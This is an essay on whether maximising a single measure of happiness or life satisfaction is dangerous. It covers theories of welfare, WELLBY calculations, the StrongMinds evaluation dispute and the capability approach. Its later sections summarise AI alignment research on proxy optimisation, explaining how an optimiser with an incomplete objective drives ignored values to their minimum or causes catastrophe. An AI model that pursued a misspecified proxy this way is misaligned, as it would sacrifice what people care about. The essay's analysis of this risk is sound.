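# The dangers of maximising a single measure of welfare, and whether maximising people's options is safer

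## What is being maximised, and who gave the warning?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists of, and utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. In recent decades psychologists and economists have tried to measure welfare by asking people how happy or satisfied they are, and some charities and researchers now want to spend money wherever it raises those ratings most. Critics reply that any such measure leaves out part of what people care about, and that maximising it will sacrifice the part left out. Some of them add that it is much safer to maximise people's options than their happiness.

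### Three theories of welfare

A person's welfare is what is good for that person, which is narrower than what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity, which may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, though it is an open question whether giving is good for the giver. Welfare also differs from the means to it. Wealth, for example, is valuable only for what it brings, as noted in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by how much happiness they produce. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this classification, but it remains the standard one.

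According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. But Bentham puts every pleasure on one scale, so a barely sentient oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who dies at eighty. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality than others, but critics have long objected that this brings in a value other than pleasure.

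On the preference-satisfaction view, also called the desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists adopted this view because choices can be observed, while pleasure is private and hard to compare between people. But wants can be a poor guide to welfare. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire each morning for another dose, with a free supply that never runs out. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would improve a person's life. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires people would still have if they were fully informed.

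Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. A theory that lists several such goods is a form of value pluralism, the view that several different things are good in themselves. The usual objection is that the theory is elitist, because it implies that something can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid view, in which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

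### What the surveys ask

Subjective wellbeing is how people say they feel and how they rate their own lives. The main question in official surveys is about life satisfaction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that recommends standards for official statistics, gives this wording in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD tells interviewers that it wants people's considered judgement rather than their current mood. According to its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of OECD member countries collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys by 2023.

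The World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries, uses a similar measure, the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder with the worst possible life for them at step 0 and the best possible life at step 10, and say which step they are on. In the 2026 edition, Finland came first with an average of 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45.

Questions about momentary feeling are different in kind. The OECD's module asks how much of yesterday people felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Since anyone's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD reserves these questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where odd days even out. (It has a further question on whether people find the things they do in life worthwhile, which is neither a feeling about yesterday nor a verdict on life as a whole.)

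Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, report that respondents give quite different answers when asked about life as a whole than when asked about their feelings now or yesterday. Feelings depend heavily on the events of the day, while ratings of life depend more on lasting circumstances and vary more between countries. Someone nursing a dying parent may report a day of sadness and worry and still rate their life eight out of ten. "Maximise happiness" is therefore an ambiguous instruction, because it doesn't specify which of the two to maximise.

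### A theory, a measure and a decision

A theory of the good, a measure and a maximand are easy to confuse. A theory of the good is a view about what makes lives go well. A measure is a number that tracks how well they go, closely or loosely. A maximand is the quantity that someone has decided to make as large as possible. Someone can accept a theory but distrust every available measure of it, or find a measure informative but refuse to maximise it.

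The OECD and the World Happiness Report ask people almost the same question, but they differ on how wellbeing relates to other goods. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of a good life, alongside income, health, safety, knowledge and social connections. The World Happiness Report defines wellbeing as the quality of life as a person experiences it and calls it "the ultimate good". It holds that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help us to feel good.

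That second position is close to hedonism. Yet the report ranks countries by the ladder rather than by feelings, and the reason given is that judgements of life as a whole are more complete and more stable. This may well be sensible for comparing countries, but it makes the ladder score a proxy, a simpler quantity used in place of what its users care about. According to a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, anyone who thinks welfare is life satisfaction holds a kind of desire theory, one about desires for one's life as a whole. If so, a hedonist who maximises life satisfaction is maximising a proxy for welfare.

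According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications by itself, since a person could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and also hold that nobody may interfere with how others live. Getting from "only pleasure is good for people" to "make the total of pleasure as large as possible" requires a further premise, which utilitarians accept but someone who thinks that rights limit what we may do for the sake of the total does not.

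A council can try to improve a measure of welfare, raise it to a satisfactory level, or maximise it. Suppose the people of a town rate their lives at 6.0 on average, and the council has two plans. Plan A would raise the average to 6.4 and harm nothing. Plan B would raise it to 6.5 but destroy the town's archive, which hardly anyone visits. A council that wants to *improve* life satisfaction can choose either plan, since both beat 6.0, so it can choose plan A to save the archive. A council that *satisfices*, meaning it aims for enough of something rather than as much as possible, can do the same if it has settled on 6.3 as enough. A council that *maximises* average life satisfaction has to choose plan B. The archive can affect its choice only if losing it would lower the score, or if two plans have equal scores and it needs to break the tie.

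All three councils could use the same survey. The OECD recommends that statisticians publish both the average and the share of people who answer four or below. A government that aimed to get everyone above four, and then turned to other things, would be satisficing with a measure that another government maximises.

### Options as well as outcomes

The rival to happiness in this debate comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued from 1979 onwards that assessing how well people are doing requires looking at what they can do and be, not only at what they own or how they feel. Sen calls anything a person is or does a "functioning", such as being well fed, voting or being a parent. Feeling happy is one functioning among many. A "capability" is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford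 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who has a legal right to vote but lacks the capability because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no transport.

Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, explained why opportunities should count by comparing fasting with starving. If two people have eaten nothing for a week, one fasting with a full larder and the other too poor to buy food, their bodies may be in the same state. They would then score the same on an index of nourishment, even though only the person fasting could have chosen to eat.

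Sen made this precise by distinguishing *x*, the combination of functionings that a person actually achieves, from the capability set *S*, which contains all the combinations from which the person can choose. The fasting person's set includes eating well, while every combination in the starving person's set includes going hungry. We can account for this difference in two ways. We can judge welfare by *x* and *S* together, so that the same achievement counts for more when the person had good alternatives. Or we can include the choice in the description of the achievement and write it as *x/S*, meaning "*x*, chosen when the rest of *S* was available", which makes fasting and starving different functionings.

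*S* contains combinations of opportunities rather than single ones, which matters when taking one opportunity rules out another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent in a society with little public support, who could take a job with long hours and feed the family, or stay at home and look after the children. A list of single opportunities would include both feeding the family and looking after the children, but no combination in the parent's capability set includes both.

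None of this is yet a proposal to maximise anything. Sen argues that evaluation should look at functionings and capabilities, but he does not give a single formula for it. Martha Nussbaum, the other leading figure in this tradition, listed ten central capabilities and argued that governments should bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each, without trading one off against another. That is closer to satisficing, although she leaves open what justice requires above the minimum. Maximising capabilities would also require a way to rank whole sets of options, perhaps by value weighting, which counts options by how much they matter rather than by how many there are.

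### The warning and the exemption

The present argument grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Holden Karnofsky, one of its most influential funders, warned the movement about its central idea in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (September 2022). Maximisation, Karnofsky wrote, is perilous "unless you're sure you have the right maximand", and effective altruists do not agree on what the good is, let alone how to measure it. Karnofsky offered this as an intuition rather than a worked-out case, and thought the movement had mostly escaped the danger because its members were moderate people with mixed values. He recommended more pluralism and moderation, but did not propose anything better to maximise.

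Two weeks later David Manheim, in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* (2022), denied that effective altruism requires maximising. He was the more pessimistic of the two about the danger, and thought that a maximising outlook was already doing the movement substantial damage.

Karnofsky worried about maximising the good in general. On 13 January 2023 the political scientist Ryan Briggs applied that worry to human welfare, in an essay urging effective altruists to think in terms of capabilities. Briggs held that it applies fully to money, happiness and subjective wellbeing, but much less to capabilities, because these are options and people decide for themselves what to do with them. Briggs called capabilities a lot safer to maximise, but did not claim that maximising them was safe. After a reader objected, Briggs accepted that the capability approach itself is a view about what to compare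 when we compare people's welfare, and that the maximising was an effective altruist's addition.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several things make a life go well, or at least we cannot be confident that only one does.
2. Any single measure of happiness or life satisfaction leaves some of them out, or tracks them badly.
3. Whoever maximises a measure will give up any amount of what it leaves out for a further gain in the measure, however small.
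4. So maximising happiness or life satisfaction endangers other things that matter, and the danger grows with the power of whoever does it.
5. Maximising people's options, weighted by their value, is much less dangerous, because people can use their options to pursue whatever the maximiser overlooked.

A committed hedonist will reject step 1, which leaves the smaller worry that surveys may be a poor guide to pleasure. Step 5 needs separate support because an index of options is also a single quantity. Step 3 therefore applies to it as much as to happiness, unless something about options keeps the losses small.

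## Why judge welfare by a single measure?

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed judging every act and law by its effect on the total of pleasure and pain. He wanted to count how long and intense a pleasure is, how certain it is, and how many people feel it. But he had no way to measure any of these, and economists later judged welfare by people's choices instead. The British economist Richard Layard, an editor of the World Happiness Report, revived Bentham's proposal in *Happiness* (2005), arguing that surveys can now provide the measurements Bentham lacked.

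Layard agrees with the World Happiness Report that other goods matter because of how they make us feel. He argues that if we ask why health matters, we can point to the pain of illness and to everything illness stops people enjoying, and we can give similar answers about income or freedom. But if we ask why it matters whether people feel good or bad, we can give no further reason, and Layard thinks we need none. The Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* similarly says that autonomy is valuable because it contributes to happiness, but that "it's people's happiness that ultimately matters".

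One of the institute's staff, replying to Briggs in a personal capacity, accepted an awkward consequence of this view: an unhappy billionaire has a stronger claim to help than a happy farmer. (In practice there are plenty of unhappy farmers, and they are much cheaper to help.)

Layard's chain of questions shows that happiness is worth having for its own sake, but not that every such chain ends at happiness. Someone who wants to know how the universe began may, when asked why, answer that they just want to know. The argument will mostly persuade people who already treat happiness as their final reason for wanting things.

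### Choosing between unlike benefits

The same staff member also made the more practical argument to Briggs that everyone cares about many things, such as achievement, children, art, knowledge and religious belief, but we have to make trade-offs between them, which requires a common unit.

Suppose a donor can fund therapy for depressed women, cash for poor families, or flour fortified with iron. Therapy lowers scores on a depression questionnaire, cash raises spending, and iron reduces anaemia. A donor who refuses to compare these benefits will still spend the money on something, and so will trade one benefit for another without considering how much of each is worth giving up. Pluralists can see the force of this argument, although some deny that the things they value fit on one scale. But the argument only supports using some common unit, which could be money, as governments have long used.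 To prefer life satisfaction, we need some reason to think that people's ratings of their lives are a better measure of their welfare than their spending is.

### Who knows what matters?

The main reason given is that people predict their own feelings badly, which psychologists call affective forecasting error. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman surveyed students in California and the Midwest for *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998). The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, yet both expected Californians to be more satisfied, apparently because the comparison made them think about the weather. The institute's staff member argued that people tend to underrate things that are hard to imagine and hard to get used to.

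Depression may be an example. The Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) reports that in high-income countries, depression typically goes with a fall of 1.3 points in life satisfaction, unemployment with a fall of about 0.5, and a doubling of income with a rise of 0.2. These figures are partly correlations, but few people would have guessed that the difference for depression is more than six times the difference for a doubled income.

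HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes a case in which two methods of valuing the harm from flooding gave different answers. Researchers compared the life satisfaction of Anglian Water customers who had been flooded with that of customers who had not, and converted the difference into money. For sewage inside the home, this came to about £145,000 per property. When surveys instead asked people what they would pay to avoid the risk, the figure was £101,500. We would expect this gap if people underestimate a harm they haven't lived through. However, the lower figure is based on a hypothetical risk and the higher one on actual floods, so they don't value quite the same thing.

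Errors in predicting feelings undermine a choice only if the person's aim was to feel a certain way. Someone who emigrates to escape censorship, expecting to be lonelier abroad, has not made a mistake if they do become lonelier.

Defenders also say that asking people to rate their own lives is less paternalistic than consulting an expert's list. The staff member called the capability approach, as Briggs presented it, deeply paternalistic, and asked how anyone could decide which capabilities to prioritise without asking people how much they value them. When people rate their lives as a whole, each person decides what to count, so a monk and a stockbroker can both answer eight for different reasons. Briggs replied that the paternalist is whoever picks one functioning, such as happiness, and maximises it for everyone.

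I find it hard to give either side a clean win here.

Measuring life satisfaction lets people set their own standards, provided that we can trust their answers, but the evaluator still decides that satisfaction is what counts. The argument also fits badly with the one about forecasting. Economists often say that donors should give poor people cash, because people know best what they need. The Happier Lives Institute calls this a reasonable starting view, but replies that people have imperfect information and often cannot buy therapy even if they want it. A donor who funds therapy for someone who would rather have had the money may well make that person happier than cash would, but is not deferring to their judgement.

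### How a WELLBY works

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. To count a programme's WELLBYs, we multiply the number of people by the average gain in points and by the number of years the gain lasts. Dividing the programme's cost by this total gives the cost per WELLBY.

HM Treasury illustrates this with two imaginary programmes for patients in deprived areas. The first costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over the year. The second, which offers group support, costs £550 and raises it by 0.55. Suppose a health service has £1.1 million to spend.

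| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| People reached | 550 | 2,000 |
| Average gain in points | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Years | 1 | 1 |
| WELLBYs | about 350 | 1,100 |
| Cost per WELLBY | about £3,200 | £1,000 |

Programme 1 helps each patient more, but programme 2 ranks higher because the same money reaches nearly four times as many people. A gain of a tenth of a point for each of ten people counts as much as a gain of one point for one person.

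Valuing programmes that save lives requires a further assumption, because dead people have no life satisfaction score. One method takes a person's expected life satisfaction, subtracts a "neutral point" at which life is no better than death, and multiplies by the years gained. For malaria nets, the charity evaluator GiveWell cites an average satisfaction of 4.95 and 50 extra years of life. Saving a life is then worth about 220 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0.5, but about 150 if it is 2, and we cannot learn which to use from any survey of life satisfaction.

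### Official use and charity rankings

In 2021 HM Treasury set the value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to its background paper, officials based the lower figure on the value they already placed on a year of good health, and the upper one on research into what people would pay for more life satisfaction. At £13,000 per WELLBY, both imaginary programmes would be worth several times what they cost.

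That guidance is still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for assessing spending proposals, defines the WELLBY and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for its value. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance, she cited the 2021 text and announced no revision, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026). The Scottish Government has used the method to put a value on moving someone from unemployment into work when evaluating its child poverty programmes.

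Charity evaluators use WELLBYs to rank very different programmes. In the World Happiness Report, Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) published what they call the first global review of this kind. They found that the best charities were hundreds of times more cost-effective than others. By March 2026 the Happier Lives Institute had gathered 24 estimates from four evaluators, ranging from $9.49 to $8,691 per WELLBY. Much of the gap arises because help costs far more in Britain than in poor countries. The evaluators also use different methods. Nobody has yet estimated the cost per WELLBY of a large general charity such as Oxfam.

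The cheapest WELLBYs come from Pure Earth's campaign against lead in cosmetics in Ghana. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that the campaign gives each person 0.025 WELLBYs for 23 cents. Nobody would notice a gain that small, so the ranking depends heavily on the assumption that small gains add up.

### The dispute over StrongMinds

StrongMinds treats depression through group therapy led by trained lay workers, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. The Happier Lives Institute once estimated that it produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000. In March 2023 GiveWell recalculated the figure as 17, with a plausible range from 3 to 57. Both estimates started from the same initial effect on depression, measured in standard deviations (SDs), a unit based on how widely scores vary between people.

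| | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect | 0.8 SDs | 0.8 SDs |
| Extra discounts for bias and weaker results at scale | none | × 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| People in the household | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Benefit to each other member, as a share of the client's | 53% | 15% |
| Points of life satisfaction per SD | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per client, household included | 13.2 | 1.8 |
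| Cost per client | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The largest disagreement was over how much therapy benefits the patient's family. The institute had relied on three studies of therapy for families with a sick or injured child, where a parent's recovery may matter more to the child than it would in an ordinary household. In one of these studies the parents' depression had got worse, and correcting the institute's misreading of that result lowered the 53% to 38%. GiveWell also became more sceptical of the estimate because the institute's figures implied that treating about 20 people could be worth more than saving a child's life, which GiveWell thought implausible.

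The Happier Lives Institute later cut its estimate from 62 to 30 in *Talking through depression* (2023). *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) raised it to 40, but with an effect of 1.80 WELLBYs per client, almost exactly GiveWell's best guess. The remaining difference between 40 and 17 comes from the cost of treatment, which had fallen to about $45.

Even the figure of 1.80 depends on the weight given to one discouraging trial. In *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, Baird, Özler and colleagues tested group therapy on adolescent girls at risk of depression. The Happier Lives Institute calculates that if this trial were the only evidence, StrongMinds would produce 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than handing out cash. The institute gives the trial a weight of 20%, because a partner organisation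 ran the programme with inexperienced young facilitators and 44% of the girls attended no sessions. Those are good reasons to discount the trial, but they don't determine how large the discount should be.

*Evaluating the Effects of StrongMinds Community-Based Group Interpersonal Therapy on Depression* (Naisanga, McManus and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that should provide better evidence. The trial will be independently led, take place in 100 Ugandan villages, and also survey other members of the household. In StrongMinds' own pilot, with about 200 women and girls, the treated group averaged 6.70 on the Cantril ladder after three months, compared with 4.11 for the control group. That gap is twice the usual difference between people with and without depression in rich countries, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the charity wanted.

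The two evaluators disagreed by more than a factor of four despite using a common unit. Because they shared that unit, they could find out which assumptions they disagreed about, and one of them then changed its mind.

### Comparing programmes and maximising without limit

Using WELLBYs to choose between therapy and cash carries little risk. Both programmes help people, neither destroys much, and a mistake in the ranking means that some money does less good than it could have. Maximising life satisfaction without limit is more dangerous, because it would lead the imaginary town to lose its archive.

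HM Treasury's 2021 guidance allows officials to treat wellbeing as the sole outcome only where it captures everything important that a proposal affects, and tells them to use a broader analysis where it doesn't. The Treasury's Green Book adds that a single summary metric is not enough to judge value for money. *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, by Christian Krekel and colleagues at the London School of Economics, goes further and defines the value of a policy as its effect on citizens' life satisfaction.

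The Happier Lives Institute is somewhere in between. It recommends StrongMinds ahead of Pure Earth, despite Pure Earth's better number, because the evidence for StrongMinds is stronger. That caution is about whether the number is right and doesn't limit how far to pursue happiness. Its *2025 Annual Review* (2026) gives its ambition as lives with "as much joy, and as little suffering, as possible", though the institute also studies how to divide resources when we are unsure which moral theory is correct. Bentham and Layard both made the greatest happiness the goal of policy. The need for a common unit cannot justify that goal, since it only gives us a reason to compare. Anyone who wants to maximise happiness without limit also has to show that nothing else matters in the end, which means relying on Layard's chain of questions.

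## Why can maximising a good measure make things worse?

Happiness and life satisfaction are good, and a programme that raises them has usually helped someone. Karnofsky warned against making one of them the only aim. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he argued that maximising X means putting everything else aside for X. A maximiser will keep a promise, help a friend at an inconvenient time or study a subject with no practical use only if it raises X. Karnofsky doubted that any choice of X, combined with any method of calculation, would reproduce all the rules of thumb that people follow in order to be decent. Maximisers therefore risk damaging things whose importance they haven't noticed.

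Economists call a similar problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school that drills its pupils for a test may raise their scores without teaching them more, so parents learn less from the scores. Karnofsky's worry applies even when the measure stays accurate. A survey might record people's happiness perfectly while the pursuit of happiness destroyed something else they cared about.

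### The last gains cost the most

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to found effective altruism, explained in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, why maximising a measure tends to do the most damage at the end. When someone takes up running, training for faster times at first also makes them fitter and happier. If they carry on until speed is all they care about, they may reach their best possible time but sacrifice much of their career, their relationships and the good they were doing for other people.

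Ord explains that there are many ways to improve any one thing, and we begin with those that achieve the most and sacrifice the least. The last options left add very little to the aim and do great harm to everything else. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that these are the options we were most reluctant to take. Nobody would give up their job and take heroin all day unless they cared only about feeling good. Ord compared this with government targets for hospital waiting times, which work fairly well until hospitals start to sacrifice the quality of care to meet them.

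Ord concluded that stopping slightly short of the maximum makes us much less vulnerable to mistakes about the goal. If we could save 1 life, 99 lives or 100, it matters most that we don't save only 1. Going from 99 to 100 matters far less, and may not be worth it if it damages something else. Ord thought this restraint also makes sense for people who are certain that only happiness matters. They still have to work with others who disagree, and they can keep those people's cooperation by giving up only the last few gains in happiness.

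Ord's picture depends on the harmful options coming last, as they do for a runner who also cares about things other than speed. A runner who cares only about speed has no reason to put off taking steroids if they are the easiest way to get faster. Similarly, a council that counts only life satisfaction might close the town's archive in its first week. Easing off protects us only if some other concern has already led us to leave the harmful options until last.

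### Would better maximising avoid the trouble?

In denying that effective altruism requires maximising, Manheim relied on the philosopher William MacAskill's two-part definition: working out how to do the most good with given resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. Only the first part is about maximising, and it covers only the resources someone sets aside for doing good. A person could search for the best charity, give it a tenth of their income and otherwise live as they like. Manheim thought that moderate pressure towards a poorly understood goal usually improves things greatly, and that trouble starts when people optimise before they know what the goal is.

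A reader objected that opportunities to do good differ enormously, so funding one programme at the 99th percentile is probably better than funding two at the 90th. The World Happiness Report's review of charities supports this, as it found that the best were hundreds of times more cost-effective than others. A donor who settles for a fairly good charity can therefore do much less good. But under Manheim's distinction, a donor can search hard for the best charity without sacrificing everything else in life to it.

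Other readers held that a competent maximiser would avoid Karnofsky's pitfalls. Lying and breaking promises usually backfire, so someone who counted all the consequences would be honest. One added that if constant calculation leads to bad results, a person who cares about results should decide in some other way. Utilitarians have long accepted this. Ord described how they distinguish between a criterion for judging whether an act was right and a decision procedure for choosing what to do. For example, someone who asks at breakfast which cereal would make them happiest, and then whether chewing more slowly would help, will probably end up less happy than someone who just eats.

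Karnofsky anticipated this reply and gave two answers. He thought honesty is good in itself as well as useful, so he would be uneasy with an argument for dishonesty even if its reasoning seemed sound. He also thought spreading a goal can be bad for the goal. If 80% of the utilitarians in a movement concluded that their theory requires honesty and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the dishonest minority could make the whole movement untrustworthy, and the others would then have less reason to stay honest.

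If a goal leaves something out, pursuing it more skilfully makes things worse, because a skilled maximiser will find ways to score higher by sacrificing what was left out, and a clumsy one would miss them. Greater skill helps people who have the right goal but pursue it clumsily.

### Happiness and beauty

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) works out conditions under which such a loss must happen. In his model, a proxy depends on only some of the features that make the world good. Neth studies proxy failure, in which pushing the proxy higher eventually lowers the true value. He takes the term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023).

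In his example two things matter, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value of the world is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of happiness or beauty uses twice as many resources as the one before, so putting everything into one of them is wasteful. The true value is highest when the resources are divided evenly, with 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. That gives about 3.32 units of each and a total of 6.64.

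Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises happiness alone. The world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. The planner uses the spare 4 to increase happiness, then starts moving resources from beauty to happiness.

| Step | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spend the spare resources | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
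| Cut beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Cut beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Cut beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Happiness rises at every step. True value rises at first, returns to its starting level when beauty has fallen to 2, and ends far below it. Each unit of beauty the planner gives up also adds less happiness than the one before, as we would expect from Ord's account. The first unit adds 0.42 units of happiness, and the last adds only 0.08.

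Whether the planner does harm overall depends on the starting point. If the world had begun with 2 units of each, worth 4 in total, the planner would have reached the same outcome, worth 4.25, and made the world slightly better.

Neth therefore distinguishes two losses from maximising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is how much worse the resulting world is than the best achievable one, which is about 2.4 units here wherever the world starts. *Actual proxy loss* is how much worse the resulting world is than the starting one. It is 1.75 units for the world that starts with 3 of each, and −0.25 (a small gain) for the world that starts with 2 of each. Learning to measure beauty properly, and then maximising the true value, would be worthwhile if it used up less than 2.4 units.

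### Why the omitted things disappear

The planner ends with no beauty, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Neth's model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when people give a machine an incomplete list of what they care about. They assumed that every feature uses up resources and that the proxy rises whenever any feature it counts rises. They proved that if maximising the proxy settles at some point, every feature the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible level.

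Suppose, for contradiction, that the planner had made happiness as large as possible and some beauty was left. Removing a little of the beauty would free some resources without lowering the proxy, which ignores beauty. Spending those resources on happiness would raise the proxy, so happiness was not yet as large as possible.

The theorem does not show that the result is bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out. If beauty were worth very little, a world without it might be the best one available. They proposed compactness as a condition that would guarantee harm. Compactness means that, for any minimum level of value, however low, going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either infeasible or below that minimum.

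They proved that when, and only when, this condition holds, every proxy that leaves something out can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome, provided that the ignored feature can fall far enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −10 (extreme ugliness), the planner would end with 4.32 units of happiness and a total value of −5.68.

Neth objects that compactness is in one way too weak. It guarantees harm only if the ignored feature can fall low enough, which it may not. The example satisfies compactness, yet a planner who starts with 2 units of each does some good, because beauty can't fall below zero.

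Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad a world can be. We could then set the acceptable level below that limit, and every feasible world would reach it, however ugly. He illustrates this by rescaling the values in the example to between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of worlds. Compactness then fails, but the planner sacrifices beauty exactly as before.

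Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every feasible world with the highest true value has at least one ignored feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best world. Under *Actual Balance*, some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

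In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, because the best point includes 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds only if the world starts with a total above 4.25, which is the most that a world without beauty can be worth. Starting with 3 units of each is enough, but starting with 2 of each isn't. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of worlds, possibly with gaps, so pluralists who doubt that we can give each world an exact value can still use the argument.

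Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because he thinks the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. But how plausible it is depends on which feature the measure ignores. The town's archive satisfies the condition only if no achievable rise in life satisfaction could make up for losing it, and few people would think that about one archive. That claim is much easier to believe about knowledge in general, or about freedom, though a hedonist will deny that either matters apart from its effect on happiness.

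Actual Balance is also more likely to hold where life is already good. In a famine, people may have so little of anything they value that even a single-minded effort to reduce their misery would leave them better off.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem describes the eventual result of maximising a proxy. Reaching it might take a year or a thousand years, and true value may rise for much of that time. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that nothing else interferes. In practice, a government may lose an election or a charity may run out of money long before the ignored features reach their minimum. Neth accepts that a lack of control can prevent proxy failure, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

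The assumption about scarcity is especially doubtful for happiness. In the model, cutting an ignored feature always frees resources and never lowers the proxy. But many things that a happiness survey doesn't ask about help to make people happy. A planner who abolished friendship to free up people's time would make them miserable, and so would have reason to keep as much friendship as happiness required. The proof fails here because removing even a little friendship would lower the proxy.

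A happiness maximiser will therefore mostly cut things that people don't miss, such as an archive that nobody visits or a freedom that nobody expects to use. If Layard is right about how much other goods affect our feelings, maximising happiness would preserve much of what pluralists value. But it would preserve only as much of each good as was best for happiness, and a pluralist might want more.

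Even when cutting the ignored features frees resources, a proxy is harmless if it reaches its maximum at the same point as the true value. Neth gives an example in which the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. A unit of resources does twice as much good when spent on *y* as on *x*, so spending everything on *y* maximises both the proxy and the true value.

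A proxy may also do good if the person or system maximising it is weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves this for a model of artificial agents and calls the result Goldilocks' law. However little information proxies carry about the true goal, some proxy will improve on present performance if the agent's abilities are limited enough. Most charities are weak maximisers in this sense, which is one reason ranking them by WELLBYs is fairly safe.

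### When the measure is wrong

The planner in Neth's example measured happiness perfectly, but inaccurate measures bring a further danger that doesn't depend on scarcity. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that what happens to a goal as we push a measure of it higher and higher depends on how often the gap between the two is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines the case without a problem, in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.

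Suppose a donor scores a thousand programmes and funds the one with the highest score. Each score combines the programme's true effect with some error. If all the errors are small, the winner is probably excellent. But if a few errors are enormous, the winner may be an ordinary programme whose evaluators greatly overestimated its effect. This complicates the objection to Manheim, because large differences between charities are a good reason to look for the best one only if their true effects differ by more than the errors in our estimates.

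*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a proxy must be before we can rule out disaster. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, so there are four possible outcomes. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because then they crash. If a proxy matches these values for three of the four outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, maximising it causes the crash.

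The same thing can happen with any number of outcomes. If people regard none of them as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about just one can be ruinous. If people regard some as perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about more outcomes to be ruinous.

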